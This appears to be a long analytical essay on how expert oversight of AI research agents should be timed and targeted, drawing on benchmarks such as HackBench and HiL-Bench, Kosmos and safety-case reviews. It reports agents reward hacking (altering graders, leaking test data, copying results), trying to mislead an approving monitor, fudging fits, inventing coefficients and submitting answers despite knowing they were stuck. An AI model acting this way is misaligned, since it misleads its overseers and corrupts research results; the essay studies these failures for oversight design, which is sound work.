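An agent can run working code, report real numbers and still draw the wrong conclusion. Unlike a stalled run, this error doesn't show up in the score. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to find a pattern in the arrival times of light that would distinguish muons from electrons in a simulated detector. In seven of 28 runs, the agent got a result that looked right but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted or that it had tested too narrowly to support.

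Three of the five agents with an open-ended brief made the same mistake in interpreting the share of an event's light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of its duration. At 10 metres, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which the agents attributed to a sharper initial flash from electrons. But at 25 metres both shares were 0.51, and in the first nanosecond at 10 metres muons had the larger share (0.37 against 0.17). Electron events contain more light, so a few late photons stretch their duration, and most of the light then falls within the first quarter.

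People use explanations to predict where a result will hold, so a wrong explanation can do harm even when the result is real. If a training method lowers a model's deception score only because the model has learned to recognise the test, the method will fail once people use the model.

### Bug, leak, hack, noise or discovery

A surprising result may come from a bug, a leak of test answers to the model, reward hacking, or chance variation. An expert tries to rule these out before calling the result a discovery. The checks needed depend on the kind of surprise.

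| Explanation | The result is too good | Conditions don't differ | The result reverses on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | The scoring code counts wrong answers as right | A setting never takes effect, so every condition runs the same program | The analysis swaps two labels or miscalculates a statistic |
| Leak | The training data include the test answers | Every condition can see the answers, so all score near the maximum | The old data gave away the answers and the new data don't |
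| Reward hacking | The agent altered the grader or reported only its best run | The agent copied one set of results into every condition | The method exploited a quirk of the old test |
| Noise | The agent picked the best of many tries | The samples are too small to show a difference | One of the samples was unrepresentative |
| Discovery | The gain survives fresh data and a fair comparison | The same test does detect a difference already known to exist | The explanation predicts where the effect will reverse |

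Some of these checks take a minute. In the cross-validation paper from Liu and colleagues' experiment, eight methods had identical results, which an expert would immediately recognize as a sign that something was broken. Other checks need some statistics. The agents in Chen and colleagues' August study tried roughly 150 methods per run. If all 150 had been equally good, chance alone would typically have made the best score about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

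Fei and colleagues found that agents don't reliably make these checks. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) also cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected, so it makes sense to check first that a surprising number appears in the logs.

All three kinds of surprise came up in two projects that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In each project, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper, along with six days and $3,000 for model fees. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that its data have changed. Each paper's original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

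In the personas project, an AI reviewer demanded stronger experiments. The agent later gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and its main claim no longer held. In the tables project, a replication on a second model seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, but the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. In both projects, the agent resolved an anomaly without help. But in the second, the correction restored a conclusion the agent had already committed to. It might have checked less carefully if the replication had agreed with it.

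The agent handled the negative finding itself much worse. It tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents could find a faulty statistic and an unfair comparison, but they misjudged how much they could conclude from a failed experiment.

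### Finding one command in a million characters

Evidence of reward hacking is usually in the log of what the agent did, not in the result. Li and colleagues introduced HackBench, in the same paper as AutoBenchmark, to test whether AI monitors can find that evidence. HackBench contains logs from 169 runs on 13 machine-learning research tasks, one based on the weak-to-strong study. In 41 of the runs, the agent hacked on its own. In the other 128, a model inserted hacking commands into an existing log and edited the later output to match.

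The hacks include adding test data to the training set, changing the grader to keep the best run instead of the average, and returning dummy text during a speed test. The median log has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. The monitor reads the whole log and has to list the hacking commands by number.

Li and colleagues measured precision (the share of flagged commands that were hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flagged), and combined them into a score called F1:

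$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average precision of 70%, a recall of 73% and an F1 of 65. (The average F1 can be lower than both because Li and colleagues calculated F1 for each log and then averaged the results.) GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same recall, at 69%, but only 55% precision, for an F1 of 53. The weakest of the eight models, GLM-5.2, had an F1 of 32.

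Li and colleagues did not test people on this task, so we don't know whether experts would do better. People helped only with the labels, by auditing the natural hacks and settling cases where two AI auditors disagreed about the synthetic ones. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 12 hours to read a median log. If a monitor flagged a few suspicious commands, an expert might need only minutes to judge them, but on these figures the monitor would miss about a quarter of the hacks, and the expert would never see those.

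HackBench may also make monitors look better than they are. Every log in it contains a hack, so it doesn't measure how often monitors raise false alarms on honest runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did the initial screening for natural hacks, so the benchmark excludes any it missed. Li and colleagues noticed that agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, so adding a sentence that prohibits hacking may considerably reduce the checking needed after a run.

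### What experts corrected in scientific projects

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective, then analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three of the system's reports without seeing the code or papers behind those statements. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

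| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Interpretive statements were almost three times as likely to be wrong as the others. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, although statements from the same report aren't fully independent. Mitchener and colleagues think the main reason is that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

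In a study of cooled mouse brains, for example, Kosmos correctly found that nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had increased. It concluded that the brain was recycling old material rather than making nucleotides from scratch. But the dataset recorded only the amount of each compound, not how fast the brain was making it, so the data couldn't rule out new production. Someone who knows what this kind of measurement can show could spot the problem without repeating the analysis.

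An average Kosmos report contains 75 to 100 claims. If the proportions in the sample hold, 14 to 19 of them are interpretive, and an expert with little time should start with those. Mitchener and colleagues warn that finding the valuable discoveries still takes scientists a lot of time.

A physics project that Matthew Schwartz of Harvard supervised in December 2025 shows how much time such checking can take. In *vibe physics*, he describes using only text prompts to guide Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from particle collisions. Claude had a professional-looking draft within three days. Schwartz then found that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. It had also dropped one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the resulting curve to make it look better. When he asked it to verify its formulas, it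 invented coefficients that weren't in the paper.

The worst error was in the central formula, on which every later result depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first, and it took him hours to confirm that this was the problem. He then told Claude in two sentences what was wrong and what to derive instead, and Claude fixed it.

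According to Schwartz, the project took 50 to 60 hours of human oversight, 270 sessions and 110 drafts. At $150 an hour, that oversight would cost $7,500 to $9,000. Even if Claude had worked day and night for two weeks, the oversight would average 9 to 11 human minutes per agent-hour, about five times the upper limit used so far for sparse steering. The supervision wasn't brief, but it was well worth it, because Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI.

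Claude didn't know which checks to run, but when Schwartz named checks that are standard in the field, Claude ran each one in about five minutes, and each revealed bugs. An expert could write a list of such checks once and reuse it in later projects.

Agents may need less help when they have a reliable answer to compare against. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen supervised Claude Code for 12 working days as it built a program to predict how galaxies cluster. Its results had to match those of an established program for the same calculation to within about 1%. Nguyen logged 15 supervision events, and the agent resolved ten of them on its own.

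The Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, seems to have needed even less human input. AI agents played a principal investigator, several specialists and a critic, and designed nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that people wrote about 1% of the words in the conversation. They posed the question, offered guidance at key moments and tested the designs in a laboratory. According to Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025), their main standing instruction to the agents was to stay within a budget, which ruled out ideas too expensive to test.

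Word count is a poor measure of how much people contributed. Schwartz's correction was only two sentences long, but it took hours of work and rescued the paper. The 1% also excludes the laboratory work, which showed which predictions were right. Two of the 92 designs gained the ability to bind to recent variants. In *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) credit the critic agent with catching errors in code and reasoning. They also note that the quality of the results depended heavily on how people framed the agenda, and that binding alone doesn't show that a nanobody would work as a treatment.

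### Published successes are a selected sample

Schwartz suspects that many successes of "AI scientists" come from running hundreds or thousands of trials and calling the best one interesting. His own account also describes a single success, on a problem he was confident he could solve himself. It appeared on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mitchener and colleagues present seven Kosmos discoveries. For one of them, they compared reports from two points in the run, chose the earlier one because it was more cohesive, and rewrote its titles and summaries. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce the acceptances without ever mentioning the rest.

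Choosing which results to publish can make agents look better at interpretation than they are, because people may have discarded the agents' misreadings. That choice also requires an expert to interpret the results, but nobody counts it as an intervention. The stories of experts catching errors are selected too, since they come from projects where somebody was looking closely and can't include the errors that everyone missed.

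None of these projects documents an agent correctly explaining an anomaly that experts had examined and dismissed. The nearest case is a Kosmos finding about ageing in mice. Kosmos found that neurons in a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early lose activity in a family of genes that help keep a "remove me" signal off the cell's surface. Mitchener and colleagues say no one had identified this mechanism before. They found the same pattern, with smaller changes, in another group's data. People did much of the work of establishing that the overlooked mechanism was real.

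### Can a second model or a rerun do the checking?

AI review is much cheaper than expert review. One tool that Kirgis and colleagues used costs $60 per review, the price of 24 minutes of an expert's time at $150 an hour. The AI reviews also included most of the criticisms that the experts later made. For the tables project, the agent's own reviewer wrote that a failure of six hand-designed measures "does not establish no advantage", which was essentially Viet Nguyen's objection.

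But the reviews listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They also put too much trust in the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. An expert could probably read such a review in a few minutes and mark the one or two criticisms that undermine the paper, though Kirgis and colleagues did not test this. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

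Reviewers and experts may also disagree about what counts as a discovery. In the personas project, training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. Kirgis and colleagues call this potentially interesting and counterintuitive, but the agent's reviewer called what seems to be the same finding "close to definitional".

A different model can catch errors that the first one misses. In Schwartz's project, GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. Schwartz took agreement between Claude, GPT and Gemini as a good sign, but he found a few cases where all three had missed terms. AI auditors can also miss a plain factual error. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested auditors by altering claims in agents' reports to inflate the results. When one error rate was lowered from 43% to 34%, only five of nine auditors noticed, because the correct figure was in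 a notebook's output and not in the main results table.

Replication is most useful against noise. Mitchener and colleagues had an agent retest one Kosmos claim five times, and all five attempts supported it. But every attempt used the same data, so they would all have shared any flaw in it. Reruns can also repeat a mistake in reasoning, as Eulig's three agents did with their early-light measure.

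Eulig proposes a low-effort test for bad explanations, which is to change one condition of the agent's claim, such as the distance to the detector, and see whether the claim still holds. This catches claims that are too general. The remaining cases in the study needed a second test, which works only if someone already knows the correct measure, and in new research usually nobody does. Building the test into the instructions may also help. Under the open brief, three of five agents defended a wrong explanation. When Eulig told agents to use three set distances and challenge their own conclusions, none of five did, though three of these avoided the issue by simply counting photons. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests research claims by software, warns that passing such tests does not certify a claim.

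Suppose that of 100 surprising results, 40 are noise, 50 come from bugs, leaks or hacks, and 10 are discoveries. Rerunning each one with a new random seed might remove 38 of the noisy results but none of the 50, because those would recur. That leaves 62 results, of which 16% are discoveries. If a test on independently collected data then removes 40 of those 50 and the remaining noise, 20 results are left and half of them are discoveries. Agents can run both tests, so an expert would have 20 results to examine instead of 100.

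## Should the agent decide when to ask for help?

Reruns and tests on new data can cut the number of finished results an expert has to examine. During a run, something also has to decide when to stop and consult the expert. There are four main ways to time a small number of interruptions.

| Method | Procedure | Attention needed when nothing is wrong | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checkpoints | People list certain stages before the run. The pipeline stops at each one, shows its output and waits for an answer. | The same as when something is wrong | Errors between checkpoints |
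| The agent's own uncertainty | At each step the agent estimates how likely it is to be wrong, and asks if the estimate passes a threshold. | Little | Errors the agent is confident about |
| Outside triggers | Separate software looks for a plateau, disagreement between reviewing agents or an implausible result, and alerts a person if it finds one. | Little, apart from false alarms | Errors nobody wrote a rule for |
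| A person watching | Someone follows the run and steps in at will. | Constant | Errors that don't show on the screen |

### SmartPause

AutoResearchClaw, Liu and colleagues' 23-stage system, combines fixed checkpoints with a feature called SmartPause. At each stage, SmartPause estimates the system's uncertainty and pauses if the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher, so SmartPause pauses more often at stages where the researcher has often overridden the system and doesn't pause at stages the researcher nearly always approves. AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide* lists four inputs to the decision to pause: a quality score for the stage's output, the importance of the stage, the researcher's past rejection rate and the AI's confidence.

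Past overrides are a reasonable guide to where a person's input matters, but they include both corrections of wrong decisions and reversals of right ones. If *q* is again the chance that the agent is wrong, *d* the chance that the person corrects a wrong decision and *f* the chance that they overturn a right one, the person overrides the agent in a share *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f* of cases. The benefit depends on the first term minus the second. An agent that uses past overrides to decide when to ask for help will therefore pause more often at stages where the person keeps overturning good decisions, even though their input does harm there.

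Approvals can mislead the system too. According to the guide, after five or more runs the system automatically approves stages that the researcher has always approved. A stage that needs an override in 20% of runs would still get five approvals in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). A tired researcher who approves everything would train the system to stop asking for approval, and it would then get no further evidence about those stages.

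Nobody has published a test of SmartPause by itself. Liu and colleagues used it only as part of their six-stage schedule, and they never ran that schedule without SmartPause. Their advice was scripted, so the threshold had no live researcher to adapt to. According to the guide, a run of two to four hours typically takes 30 to 60 minutes of human time, or about 15 minutes per hour. That is more than seven times the upper limit used so far for sparse steering.

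### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of the attention. In the earlier formula for the value of an intervention, the gain is *qdL* − (1 − *q*)*fL* and the cost is *c*, where *L* is the loss from a wrong decision. The agent doesn't know *q*, so it has to use its own estimate, $\hat q$. Solving for that estimate gives the threshold at which it should ask:

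$$\hat q > \frac{f + c/L}{d + f}$$

Higher stakes lower the threshold, but never below *f*/(*d* + *f*), because the person might also spoil a good decision.

In the earlier example of choosing a research direction, with *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 and *L* = 100 agent-hours, ten minutes of expert time costs as much as 6.25 agent-hours, so the agent should ask if it thinks it has more than a 27% chance of being wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents succeeded on only 22% of tasks but predicted 77% success. An agent like that would put its chance of being wrong at 23% and would not ask. It would expect asking to lose about 2 agent-hours, when at its true error rate of 78% asking would gain about 31. An agent that correctly put its chance of being wrong at 50% would ask, even though it would gain only about 14 agent-hours,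 less than half as much.

If the overconfidence is constant, software can correct for it by treating a stated 77% as 22%. That works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. If it answers 77% every time, the correction can't separate its successes from its failures. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a task tended to separate the two better than estimates made after the agent had reviewed its work, although the difference wasn't always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates. Both changes take almost no effort to try.

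*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence at each step should track the chance that the whole task succeeds. Long tasks have many valid routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step is correct. But a low chance of success isn't enough reason to ask for help, since the agent may be stuck on a problem the expert can't solve either. *d* in the formula would then be close to zero, and no level of uncertainty would justify interrupting the expert.

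A separate model can provide the confidence estimate instead of the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce, describes a simple model that uses signals from an agent's entire run. Its estimates were better than those of strong baselines on eight benchmarks.

### Do agents ask at the right moments?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 programming and database tasks. They gave each task three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory instructions. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" meant. The agent could ask a simulated person questions, and the person supplied the missing detail only if the question addressed a real gap. The table shows the results for the database tasks. In the first two columns, a task counts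 as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. The benchmark is harsh by design, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time would find every gap in a task with four only about 14% of the time. The models are also several generations old, so the patterns are more informative than the scores.

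The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and built on wrong assumptions. Claude noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Software that read the reasoning and paused the run might fix that, but a better uncertainty estimate would not.

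Trinh and colleagues also let Claude ask questions after reading only the task description. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. A single round of questions at the start would therefore miss most of what the agent needs to know.

Gulati and colleagues recorded when agents chose to ask questions in 300 sessions of office work with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that agents ask about goals too late. But in their timing experiment, early answers clearly helped only on other kinds of task, so there is little evidence that the agents' timing hurt them on this office work. Claude also succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%) despite asking less often, so how often an agent asks is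 a poor measure of how well it asks.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real use, including about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops or the user interrupts.) Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Over the same range of experience, users went from letting Claude act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions to over 40%.

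The reasons for stopping suggest that Claude failed to ask some useful questions. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. But 32% of users' interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and Claude could probably have asked for some of that information. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and the data don't show whether its questions improved the work. The median turn also lasted only about 45 seconds, which is short enough for people to watch, whereas few will watch an agent that runs for two days.

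### Training agents with simulated people

Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final bonus for the share of gaps it found. On new tasks, it asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and solved more problems. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. However, every training task contained gaps and the simulated person's answers were always correct, so the model never had to learn when not to ask or what to do when the expert doesn't know.

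In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues trained agents with simulated people for a different purpose. Their method, AutoInteract, has four steps:

1. A model studies logs of real people working with coding agents. It writes instructions for imitating a user and profiles of different users, some vague and some who often change their requirements.
2. A simulated user discusses a programming task with an assistant over several turns. It can see the reference solution but must not give it away.
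3. The system keeps the conversation only if it is realistic and of suitable difficulty, meaning that a weaker model scores at most 40% and a stronger one at least 70%.
4. The model in training reads the conversation and writes the final reply. Its reward depends on whether its code passes the task's tests.

Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on the same tasks, where the model sees the full description at once. They used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

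| Model and training | Problems stated all at once | The same problems over several turns | Software tasks with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no extra training | 36.8 | 23.0 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary training | 37.1 | 36.7 | 17.0 |
| AutoInteract | 42.8 | 43.2 | 20.6 |
| 27 billion parameters, no extra training | 60.9 | 37.2 | 34.9 |
| Ordinary training | 61.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
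| AutoInteract | 60.8 | 50.6 | 38.5 |

The gains were largest when requirements arrived over several turns. But users of both models had to make more corrections after AutoInteract than before any extra training. Li and colleagues' measure of correction effort rose from 3.78 to 6.58 for the smaller model and from 2.91 to 3.44 for the larger one.

AutoInteract teaches an agent to make better use of what people tell it, which raises *d* and makes each interruption more valuable. It doesn't teach the agent when to ask, because the conversation is already complete when the model writes its reply, and the reward depends only on the code. Who should start an interruption is therefore still an open question.

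### Errors the agent doesn't report

An agent's own uncertainty is a poor choice as the only trigger for asking for help, because an agent that is wrong without knowing it won't ask. An agent that training has rewarded for high scores may also avoid asking whether a shortcut is allowed, since it might be told no. Chen and colleagues' agents sometimes tried to mislead the monitor that approved their proposals, and an agent that does this is unlikely to ask a person about the same proposal.

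Outside triggers don't rely on the agent's honesty or self-knowledge. AutoResearchClaw includes one for implausible results. Its instructions require a small pilot with two conditions and a few random seeds, and a warning if every condition scores the same. The software then adjusts the task's difficulty before the full run. But a warning doesn't help if nothing acts on it, and the cross-validation run continued despite a warning.

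False alarms use up people's attention, but software can screen them first. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a separate model check an agent's actions for risk. When this model blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. A research system could handle a plateau similarly, by sending the agent a generic prompt to change direction and alerting an expert only if that fails. It would still miss some errors, because reviewing agents can make the same mistake as the research agent and a rule catches only what someone foresaw.

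One could address this problem by keeping the agent's self-reports and adding random audits of decisions it didn't ask about. Suppose a run involves 200 decisions and an expert can examine 20. The agent chooses the ten it is least sure of, and software picks another ten at random from the remaining 190. If 10% of those 190 are wrong, the audit will include one of the 19 errors on average, and an expert with *d* = 0.5 will catch it half the time, so the audit repairs very little in any one run.

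Audits are mainly useful for measuring how often the agent is wrong when it doesn't ask. After ten such runs, the expert will have audited 100 decisions and should have caught about five errors. The software can then lower the threshold for asking, or ignore the agent's confidence at stages where it has proved misleading. If the expert caught none, the true error rate is probably below about 6%. Audits would also continue to provide evidence about stages where SmartPause no longer stops. At ten minutes each, the 20 inputs would take 200 minutes, which stays within two minutes per agent-hour if the run lasts at least 100 agent-hours.

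The audits have to continue for as long as the agent works. Gulati and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Plaut, Zhu and Russell that, in general, an agent must keep asking for help at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. Even then, random audits are likely to miss rare disasters. If one decision in a thousand is catastrophic, 100 audits have only about a 10% chance of including one, so software should sample high-stakes decisions more heavily.

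A clean audit can also mean that the expert missed the errors, since people are poor at detecting silent ones. One way to check is to plant known faults among the audited decisions, much as Li and colleagues inserted hacks into agents' logs to test AI monitors. The share of planted faults that the expert catches estimates *d*. If it is low, the expert needs better evidence or more time per audit before a clean result means much.

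## Does the answer change when research has no clear score?

Planted faults can measure an expert's reliability only if someone knows the right answers. Nobody has an answer key for whether a new model is deceptive, or for whether a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use) holds. Most of the experiments described so far had a score, and several of their lessons don't apply without one. With a score, agents can test every idea and choose the best, so an expert doesn't need to prune the list. Agents can also use the score to reject an expert's bad suggestions, so these do little lasting harm.

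Chen and colleagues chose to study failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid relying on fallible human judgement, but someone still has to decide what the scores mean. Anthropic notes in its shorter account of the study that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the gains might not survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### How honest research could mislead

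Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents, each helping to research the alignment of the next. The findings go into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be disastrously wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

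Some researchers start from the premise that human judgement errs in consistent directions on research tasks with no clear score. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake, but alignment may not get that chance. This example shows that experts can share a wrong belief for decades, but it doesn't show how often alignment researchers do.

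Training may then make the remaining errors harder to find. An agent that learns from human approval loses the habits that reviewers object to and keeps the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors and reviewers would notice half of them. Training removes 45 of the noticeable errors and five of the others. The agent now makes half as many errors, but reviewers would catch only five of the remaining 50, so *d*, the chance that a person corrects a wrong decision, has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1.

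*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives a hint of this effect, with AI models as the reviewers. It uses an expert's ratings of critiques on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. Among critiques the expert considered nearly worthless, an untrained judge model gave very high scores to 29% of those written by models but only 10% of those written by people. Other judge models had screened the model-written critiques before they entered the collection, so the ones that got through may be those such judges overrate. But the screening was fairly weak, and the judge may instead have been biased toward the way models write.

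The other two premises concern large bodies of research. Agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, and the people who check their work may also share biases. Sound papers can still lead to an overconfident verdict if someone treats related findings as independent.

### Ten papers that rely on one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest an agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that makes its evidence worthless, and an expert who audits a flawed paper has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. The table gives the chance that all ten papers are worthless, before any audit and after audits that find nothing wrong.

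| | No audits | Three clean audits | Ten clean audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper has its own possible flaw | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 57 million | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| One shared flaw, with a fresh chance of noticing it in each paper | 20% | 3% | 0.02% |
| One shared flaw, which the expert notices in every paper or in none | 20% | 11% | 11% |

A flaw shared by every paper makes it far more likely that all the evidence is worthless. Spot checks can still expose the flaw if each audit gives the expert a fresh chance to notice it. They fail when the expert holds the same mistaken assumption, because someone who doesn't question it in the first three papers won't question it in the other seven, however many of them are audited.

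Errors do cluster among AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine models made mistakes on the same items. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel provides about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction", so a person who noticed that pattern could have corrected many of them at once.

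### High stakes and unreliable experts

Expert input may therefore be most valuable on the tasks where it is least reliable. On a fuzzy task, *L*, the loss from a wrong decision, is very large because later tests catch few mistakes and a wrong safety assessment could be catastrophic. But *d* is probably low, and *f*, the chance that the expert overturns a sound decision, may be high.

Suppose the agent is wrong 30% of the time, *f* is 0.1 and *L* is 10,000 agent-hours. If *d* is 0.2, the expert's intervention loses 100 agent-hours on average, before counting the expert's time. If *d* is 0.3, it gains 200. A small difference in the expert's reliability determines whether the intervention helps or harms, and it's hard to know which without an answer key. Choosing research directions has the same problem, since Bowkis and colleagues include it among the tasks where human judgement is systematically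 flawed.

However, the two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. An expert who wrongly rejects a sound safety assessment causes a delay, while one who misses a bad assessment may let a dangerous model into use. If a missed error counts as a loss of 10,000 agent-hours and a needless delay as a loss of 1,000, the less reliable expert saves 530 agent-hours on average instead of losing 100. This is a reason to let experts block a reassuring conclusion because of a doubt, but to require much stronger grounds before they overrule a worrying one.

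### How well do people review this kind of work?

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far. Its 25 auditors had 90 minutes with each full record of a safety project, and they were not significantly better than chance at recognising the projects that a human researcher had deliberately sabotaged. Honest mistakes may be easier to find, although training on human approval could reduce that difference.

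Experts have had more time to review real safety cases, but no answer key to check their findings against. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. That is roughly 620 hours, or about $94,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. To stay within two human minutes per agent-hour, a review that long would have to cover nearly 19,000 agent-hours of research, which is about eight days of nonstop work by 100 agents.

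DeepMind's case rested on the theory that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities in real use. They also challenged the theory. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth, which suggests that ordinary oversight can let a very harmful change through.

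Some of the problems took much less than three months to find. The case didn't define severe harm, and it left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case over problems they found very early and asked for the missing information. A brief first reading may therefore provide a good part of a review's value, though they don't report how many hours their first reading took.

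METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't safely get this evidence for a model that might cause a catastrophe as soon as it is deployed.

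In a later review, METR examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR again accepted the conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's planned changes addressed the problems in how it presented the evidence, but the argument still overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

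Such reviews need good access as well as time. For the sabotage review, METR saw the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that safety arguments hundreds of pages long can push reviewers towards checking the presentation instead of the reasoning. People wrote the documents in all these cases, so the reviews show what experts can find in a fuzzy argument, but not how well they would handle one assembled by agents.

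### Could agents help people judge the fuzzy part?

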